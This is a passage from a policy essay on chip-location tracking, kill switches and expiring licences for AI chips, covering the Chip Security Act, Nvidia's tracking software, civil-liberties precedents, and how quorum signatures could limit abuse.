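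Audits don't have this problem, because a stock count can't be turned into a kill switch, but they can miss things. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so the owner could prepare for them. The Malaysian smuggler did much the same, keeping the chips installed only until the inspectors had seen them. The June amendment would let Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies, which seems sensible. Commerce could use signal checks where smuggling is common and accept audits at sites with no outside network connection. The Action Fund gives the same answer to trade associations that say such sites could never comply.

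The signal check is software, and its main expense would probably be investigating chips that fail to respond. If 100 chips out of a million failed each day and each took an hour to check, the work would take 36,500 hours a year, or about 20 full-time staff. Supporters and opponents disagree about cost mainly because they expect different effects on foreign sales. Industry groups fear that foreign buyers will avoid American chips that report to Washington. The Action Fund argues that tracking would let the government approve more sales, and that without it the government will block sales to whole regions.

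The June amendment offers less than this. It would require the mechanisms but only have Commerce recommend possible relaxations of the export rules, so buyers would get tracking with no guarantee of easier sales. The Secretary could waive the tracking requirement only after finding that it hurt American companies, that it conflicted with national security interests, and that existing export powers hadn't solved the problem. The Secretary would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

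The amendment does address one of Reber's complaints. Its requirements exempt chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, so they don't extend to American hospitals, casino machines or game consoles. However, a manufacturer might still put the same firmware on every data-centre chip it makes.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The act's wording partly addresses the Semiconductor Industry Association's "potentially infeasible" objection. Both the May 2025 bill and the June 2026 amendment call for techniques "that are feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. If signal checks didn't work, Commerce could not properly require them, and audits would still be available.

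There is also evidence that these controls work. The Action Fund points to prototypes running on H100s and quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Action Fund calls this a trap, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it.

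The associations are still right that a prototype on a few GPUs can't show how often honest owners' chips would fail the check because of slow networks or strict firewalls, even if it shows that the timing works. Commerce could find out by starting with a few large customers and investigating every failure before widening the rule. Early mistakes would take up staff time and cause some embarrassment, but a location check doesn't stop the chip, whereas the same trial of an expiring licence could shut down a customer's business.

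FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill, describes mechanisms that would "detect and prevent smuggling". The prototypes are evidence only that such mechanisms can detect smuggling. Preventing it would depend on investigators, prosecutors, and sellers who stop supplying suspicious buyers.

### Nvidia's change of course

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer rejected kill switches and backdoors, and defended only optional software that the user controls. Representative Foster said the company's representatives were more relaxed in private about whether they could build chip tracking. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,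 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang said the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, Mollman reports.

The new requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for companies that Nvidia knows and whose machines are online. It may do less about the buyers who matter most, because a smuggler who orders from a reseller, as in the Malaysian case, might never appear on Nvidia's list of neoclouds. Nvidia's decision also does not show that the software can withstand tampering by a chip's owner.

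It also abandons part of the test Reber set in 2025, because software that a customer must run, and that helps a foreign government audit the customer, is no longer optional in any useful sense. Nvidia has accepted in practice that it may impose a feature on owners because of export law.

Reber's main arguments against kill switches were about stolen keys and added flaws in a feature that can disable hardware, so a tracking program without that power doesn't affect them. A company can reasonably agree to tell the government where a chip is but refuse to give anyone a way to stop it. Nvidia also has more reason than before to offer tracking voluntarily and on its own terms, because it has less to lose in China and Congress is considering a mandate. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced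 chips.

### The annual defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act's best chance is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that by late August the Senate's version included the act and two other chip-export bills, and that conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep all three in the final law. In mid-November House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China was growing, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

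Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the negotiators. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text, though Bloomberg had reported that they might do so that week. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

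If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 with the deadlines in Huizenga's June amendment, Commerce would have to send Congress its first report by late July 2027 and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce would have until the end of 2030 to require them. Rehman complains that these periods are far too long given the pace of AI, but Commerce could act before the deadlines.

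Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so negotiators seem to have kept inventory monitoring as an alternative to tracking. Until leaders publish the text, outsiders can't tell whether negotiators also kept the clause on kill switches or turned it into a ban.

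## Who would hold the switch and how it could be abused

A digital signature proves who approved a licence or a stop order, but not that the decision was fair. Better keys, sealed enclosures and machine-checked proofs help protect a switch from outsiders, but they don't prevent misuse by a government or chipmaker that has the right to use it.

### Computers that enforce someone else's rules

The civil-liberties case is older than AI chips. In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel and other companies were planning "trusted computing", a set of hardware changes for PCs that included attestation. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, an analysis for the EFF, accepted that the changes would improve security but objected that owners would not be able to control what their computers reported. Attestation would expose a change to a program in the same way whether a virus had made it or the owner had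 made it on purpose.

One of Schoen's examples is online banking. Some banks said they required Microsoft's browser, and people who preferred another one had it impersonate Microsoft's. With attestation, the bank could verify which browser the PC was running and turn the customer away. Schoen thought companies had been unable to dictate people's software mainly because they couldn't reliably tell what it was.

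Supporters of trusted computing replied that owners could always decline to give an attestation. Schoen answered that this choice means little if the services people need turn away anyone who declines. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, told Intel that its version of trusted computing could reduce owners' control even if owners had to opt in. Nvidia's new tracking requirement leaves foreign neoclouds a similarly limited choice, since they can refuse it only by finding another supplier.

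The EFF's remedy was "Owner Override", which would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it report any software she liked. A remote attacker couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal a virus. *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, said the idea would largely remove the technology's downside. Schoen conceded that it would also rule out some new uses, such as preventing cheating in online games, because they depend on trusting a computer while distrusting its owner. On-chip governance depends on this too, and a smuggler with physical access to the chip would use the override. A regulator therefore can't accept either this remedy or the EFF's demand for an off switch on Intel's Management Engine.

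In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hacker conference, Doctorow (2011) argued more broadly that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones a regulator dislikes. The closest anyone can get, he said, is a complete computer with extra software that watches what the owner runs and interferes with it. He therefore expected every attempt to control computers to end in spyware.

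This argument applies to some on-chip controls much more than others. A licence check that stops the whole chip can work without information about what the chip is computing, but a rule against certain kinds of training requires that information. Aarne and Petrie (2025) partly agree with Doctorow in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, writing that a chip enforcing such rules by itself would need a program able to judge whether any given computation is dangerous, which may not be feasible. It would be hard for a chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Designers therefore have to choose between a control that also stops harmless work and a more precise one that has to inspect the work.

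Doctorow also predicted that bans on programs would fail, as bans on copying music had. His prediction is less convincing for AI chips, because hardly anyone can manufacture an H100, whereas anyone can copy a song. He admitted that some future programs would frighten even him.

Both critics were defending people who owned PCs, but companies own most AI data centres. Schoen accepted that a company may control what its employees' computers run. Restricting a cloud company's GPUs gives weaker grounds for a civil-liberties complaint than restricting someone's own computer. The cloud company's customers have a stronger complaint than the company does, since they could lose the tools they use for writing and research over a dispute they have no part in.

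### What an authorised party could do

Some of the clearest warnings come from people who favour using computing power to govern AI. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warn that such governance could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and add that "some things are better ungoverned". The 2024 survey by Sastry and colleagues, which all three helped write, cites research on how centralised power has suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions. Both works also warn that giving more people access to companies' sensitive data makes leaks more likely. Neither says much about how an official would misuse a switch in practice.

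Sastry and colleagues cite *Who controls the off switch?*, a paper on smart electricity meters by Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria. According to the paper, energy companies wanted meters with a remote off switch mainly so that they could move customers who hadn't paid their bills to prepayment. In Britain, doing this without the switch could take a court order and a visit to the home. The 2010 blog post announcing the paper, published under the same title on Light Blue Touchpaper, says the companies wanted to avoid "the hassle of getting court orders".

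That hassle also protected customers, because a hearing gives people a chance to show that the bill is wrong. Expiring chip licences could remove a similar protection. A regulator could stop a data centre by not signing its next licence, without persuading a judge or sending anyone to the building, and the owner would have to find someone who could make the regulator sign. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that meters should give 14 days' notice before switching a customer to prepayment, and pointed out that prepayment meters often have a small emergency reserve. Licences stored on a chip could provide both notice and a reserve.

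The meters also show how a switch can be put to new uses. The British government planned to route the meters' messages through a central system, which would have let it cut off individual households. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that a future government could use this to black out families who missed an energy-saving target, though they saw no immediate threat of this. A chip licence would be just as easy to repurpose. The chip checks only whether the licence's signature is valid, so a regulator that began by refusing licences to smugglers could later refuse one to a company over a trade dispute without changing anything on the chip.

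Political targeting is easiest when each licence names one chip, because the regulator can then single out one owner. Aarne and Petrie describe a less selective control, a region lock that lets a chip work only if it is close enough to an authorised server. Whoever runs the server could still shut down every chip nearby, but couldn't discriminate between two companies in the same city, so a government is less likely to abuse the lock when doing so would also hurt companies it favours.

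Companies could misuse a switch too. Schoen feared that software makers would use attestation to lock out competitors. Microsoft's programs, for example, could refuse to work with Samba, a free alternative to Windows file servers. EFF (2004) listed new threats to competition among the main risks of the technology. In a licensing scheme, a chipmaker that distributed the licences could delay them for customers who also bought from its rivals. A large AI developer could lobby for conditions that smaller ones can't afford to meet, a form of the regulatory capture that Heim and colleagues warn about.

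### The H20 and the sovereignty objection

Buyers outside the United States mainly worry that a foreign government would hold the switch. China raised this concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, officials cited claims by US experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely.

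There was little public evidence. Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 had a backdoor, and CSIS doesn't mention the regulator finding any hidden function. The claim about location had some basis. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes how a start-up located an H100 to within about 500 kilometres by timing its messages to Google's data centres. But this required software that the machine's operator had chosen to run, so it wasn't evidence of secret tracking, and it had nothing to do with remote shutdown.

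It is unclear how many sales Nvidia lost because of the accusation, since US export controls were also affecting its sales in China, and Beijing was already using those controls to justify investing in Chinese chipmakers. The affair is better evidence that it takes little to make a chip politically suspect. Nvidia could deny that the H20 had a kill switch, but if US law required one, the company could only promise that Washington wouldn't misuse it.

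CSIS expects enforcement features to help rival suppliers, who could present themselves as neutral. It compares AI chips to the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had reconsidered buying, partly because of its cost and US control through its software. Kellerman points out that the F-35 has no kill switch, but its users depend on the United States for maintenance, software updates and intelligence, all of which Washington could withhold. An expiring chip licence would act faster, because the chips could stop within days.

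Kellerman says the power to track chips and disable them remotely would be "an enormous transfer of power" to the United States. He draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's ability to coerce others by controlling a central point in a network. Washington already did this with chips in 2020, when it disrupted supplies to the Chinese company Huawei by threatening to cut off manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea from American software and equipment. Kellerman thinks that in wartime Washington could plausibly order companies to disable chips they had already sold.

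The two arguments limit each other, because the more easily foreign customers can switch suppliers, the more sales a kill switch would cost American companies and the less power it would give Washington. For now, switching seems difficult. Kellerman cites estimates that Nvidia has 70 to 95% of the market for AI chip design. The European Union wants to double its share of world chip manufacturing to 20% by 2030, but is on course for only 11.7%. CSIS names France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as countries whose companies might benefit, but doesn't claim that their products are technically better. Its market argument is therefore mainly about the future, and Kellerman agrees that American power over chips would fade if Chinese designers caught up.

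One answer to the sovereignty objection is to let each country's own government license the chips on its territory. Washington could then no longer switch off a French data centre, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such licences would give the local government much more power over individual users. An authoritarian government could use this American-made tool to shut down the servers of a newspaper that criticises it, or a university's research.

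### The shutdown that needed no switch

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is a good test of how much power a chip switch would add. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and within hours the company had withdrawn its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide.

Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. The department didn't publish its legal basis. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export law is a strained fit, partly because Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access to information doesn't count as releasing it.

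The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* relays another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms firm without the White House's permission.

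Some people suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. According to the legal website Just Security, it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. None of this proves that the order was political, but Commerce had published no standard that outsiders could check it against. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that two weeks later the commerce secretary exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which meant he was deciding which organisations could use the model.

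Supporters of on-chip controls can point out that a government that can do all this with a letter has little need for a new switch. Critics can answer that the order shows how a government would use one. The Brennan Center (2026), a US civil-liberties organisation, called the ban "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration will regulate AI. The order also did some of the damage abroad that CSIS fears from on-chip controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) read it as a warning to other countries not to build their future on American AI.

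Unlike the letter, a chip licence would work without the owner's cooperation. A company can defy a letter and accept the penalties, or ask a court to suspend it and carry on in the meantime. Once a company's chip licences run out, its chips stop working no matter what it does, and a judge can restore them only by getting someone to sign new licences. A licence would also reach owners outside US jurisdiction, who can't vote out the government that holds the switch.

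A slow licence would be better for an American company than the June letter was. If seven-day licences were renewed a week early, chips would keep running for at least seven days after a refusal, which is long enough to go to court, whereas Anthropic had a few hours. But a government that issued licences could still send letters, and would presumably choose whichever was faster.

### How many signatures to require

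A quorum signature is the main technical safeguard against a single corrupt or captured official. Heim and colleagues suggest dividing control of a "start switch" for risky training among several parties with "votes" and "vetoes". They compare it to permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon alone. But unlike a nuclear weapon, a chip with an expiring licence stops working if the parties who control it refuse to act.

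Suppose that *n* people hold keys and a licence needs *k* of their signatures. A forger has to steal *k* keys. To stop the chips, enough holders must refuse to leave fewer than *k* willing to sign, and the smallest number that does this is *n* − *k* + 1. If four of five must sign, one refusal leaves four signatures, which is enough, but two refusals leave three and the chips stop. (Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block a decision at *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

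The table shows the choices with five holders. The last column assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Keys a forger needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance that the chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 23% |

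The second and third columns always add up to six, or *n* + 1 in general, so requiring each extra signature makes forgery harder but lets a smaller group shut everyone down. Petrie suggested a two-thirds quorum to protect against leaked keys. With nine regulators, that would require six signatures, so any four regulators could stop the chips by withholding theirs.

A high signature threshold protects chip owners if chips stop only on command, but makes them more vulnerable if chips need a licence to keep running. With the same four-of-five rule, a stop command needs four signatures, so two honest officials can protect a company by refusing to sign. Under the licence scheme, two officials with a grudge can shut the company down by refusing to sign its licence.

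These probabilities depend on the holders being independent. If five agency heads all answer to one president, they might refuse together, and the chance of a shutdown would then be close to 5% whatever the threshold. Giving keys to courts, an independent regulator or other countries would protect owners better than adding more keys inside one administration.

Another possible safeguard is to limit how many chips can be shut down each day. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that an energy regulator could keep its key in equipment that would transfer only a few thousand customers' meters a day to another company. With a similar cap of 1,000 stop orders a day, shutting down a million AI chips would take nearly three years, but a start-up with 1,000 chips could still be shut down in a day. The cap also can't be applied to licences, because refusing to sign one requires no equipment.

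For a treaty, Aarne and Petrie would require every major state or bloc to sign a new rule, but would let a majority, or even a single state, extend the current rule to keep chips running. If extensions also needed every signature, a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. If a single state could grant an extension, however, it could publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for some of its data centres. Requiring a majority makes that harder, but if there are only three blocs, two of them could coerce the third.

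Another proposal is to let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree before an owner's chips could be disabled. This is probably the best technical protection against political targeting. But it would be useless for US export controls if China were one of those states, because China could license every chip smuggled into the country. The safeguard therefore suits a treaty whose members all fear the same dangerous uses of AI and are not trying to restrict one another.

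### Limits on the holders

Legal limits are the usual answer to abuse by officials. Sastry and colleagues want legislation, where possible, to restrict the kinds of control a regulator can impose and the information it can demand. They also suggest judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports. In a licensing scheme, judicial review would be especially valuable if the court had its own key and could keep an owner's chips running during an appeal. The regulator then couldn't stop the chips just by refusing a license, but the second key would also be at risk of theft.

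The Anthropic order shows how easily a government can get round a limit that covers only one of its powers. Axios points out that the White House had just issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing of AI. Commerce used export law instead, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". To prevent the abuse of chip licences, a law would have to state the grounds on which officials may refuse them, whichever statute they rely on, and the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches doesn't do this.

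For now, restricting the controls to data-centre chips protects individuals well. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so a limit set there would not affect private individuals or university laboratories. But they also expect training to become cheaper, and say developers might one day link many gaming GPUs instead of using data-centre chips. A regulator would then have to choose between a weaker rule and one that covered computers in people's homes. The survey recommends reviewing the thresholds every year, which would remove outdated restrictions but also give officials a regular opportunity to add new ones.

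Aarne and Petrie's "bill of rights" would be harder for officials to change, because it would be part of the chip. A chip in a small enough cluster would always run any computation, even without a current licence. The chip could also permanently accept certain approved work, such as running a model that inspectors had found safe. If the limit were eight GPUs, a company that had lost its licences could keep serving customers with any model that fits on one server, but it couldn't train a large new one. Smugglers would get the same guarantee. Aarne and Petrie think the feature would be very difficult to build in early versions, so the first chips with a switch would probably lack it.

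The surest way to prevent abuse of a switch is to leave it out and have chips only prove what they have done. Aarne and Petrie argue that this adds little to governments' power, because the user always knows what the chip is being asked to prove and can refuse. Schoen's objection to "voluntary" attestation applies here too, since other states would treat a refusal as a sign of cheating. Ideally, the proof would reveal very little. Sastry and colleagues imagine a system in which the regulator learns only whether a computation followed the rules.

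Aarne and Petrie also have a simple model of why rival states might prefer verification to enforcement. Let *U* be the value of winning an AI race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat wins. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero, so cheating is worthwhile only if *U*(1 − *p*)*w* is more than 1. They suggest *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1. If chips only report, a rival that detects cheating can respond at once, so *w* stays near one half and cheating is worth about 0.68. If chips enforce the rules and one state has secretly disabled the controls on its own, its rivals' chips remain restricted. If that raised *w* to 0.9, cheating would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement would no longer be stable.

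The model is crude, and the result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If *U* were 2.5, a state would gain by cheating even at *w* = 0.5. But the model illustrates how a state can help write the rules for everyone's chips while secretly exempting its own, a danger that quorums don't remove.
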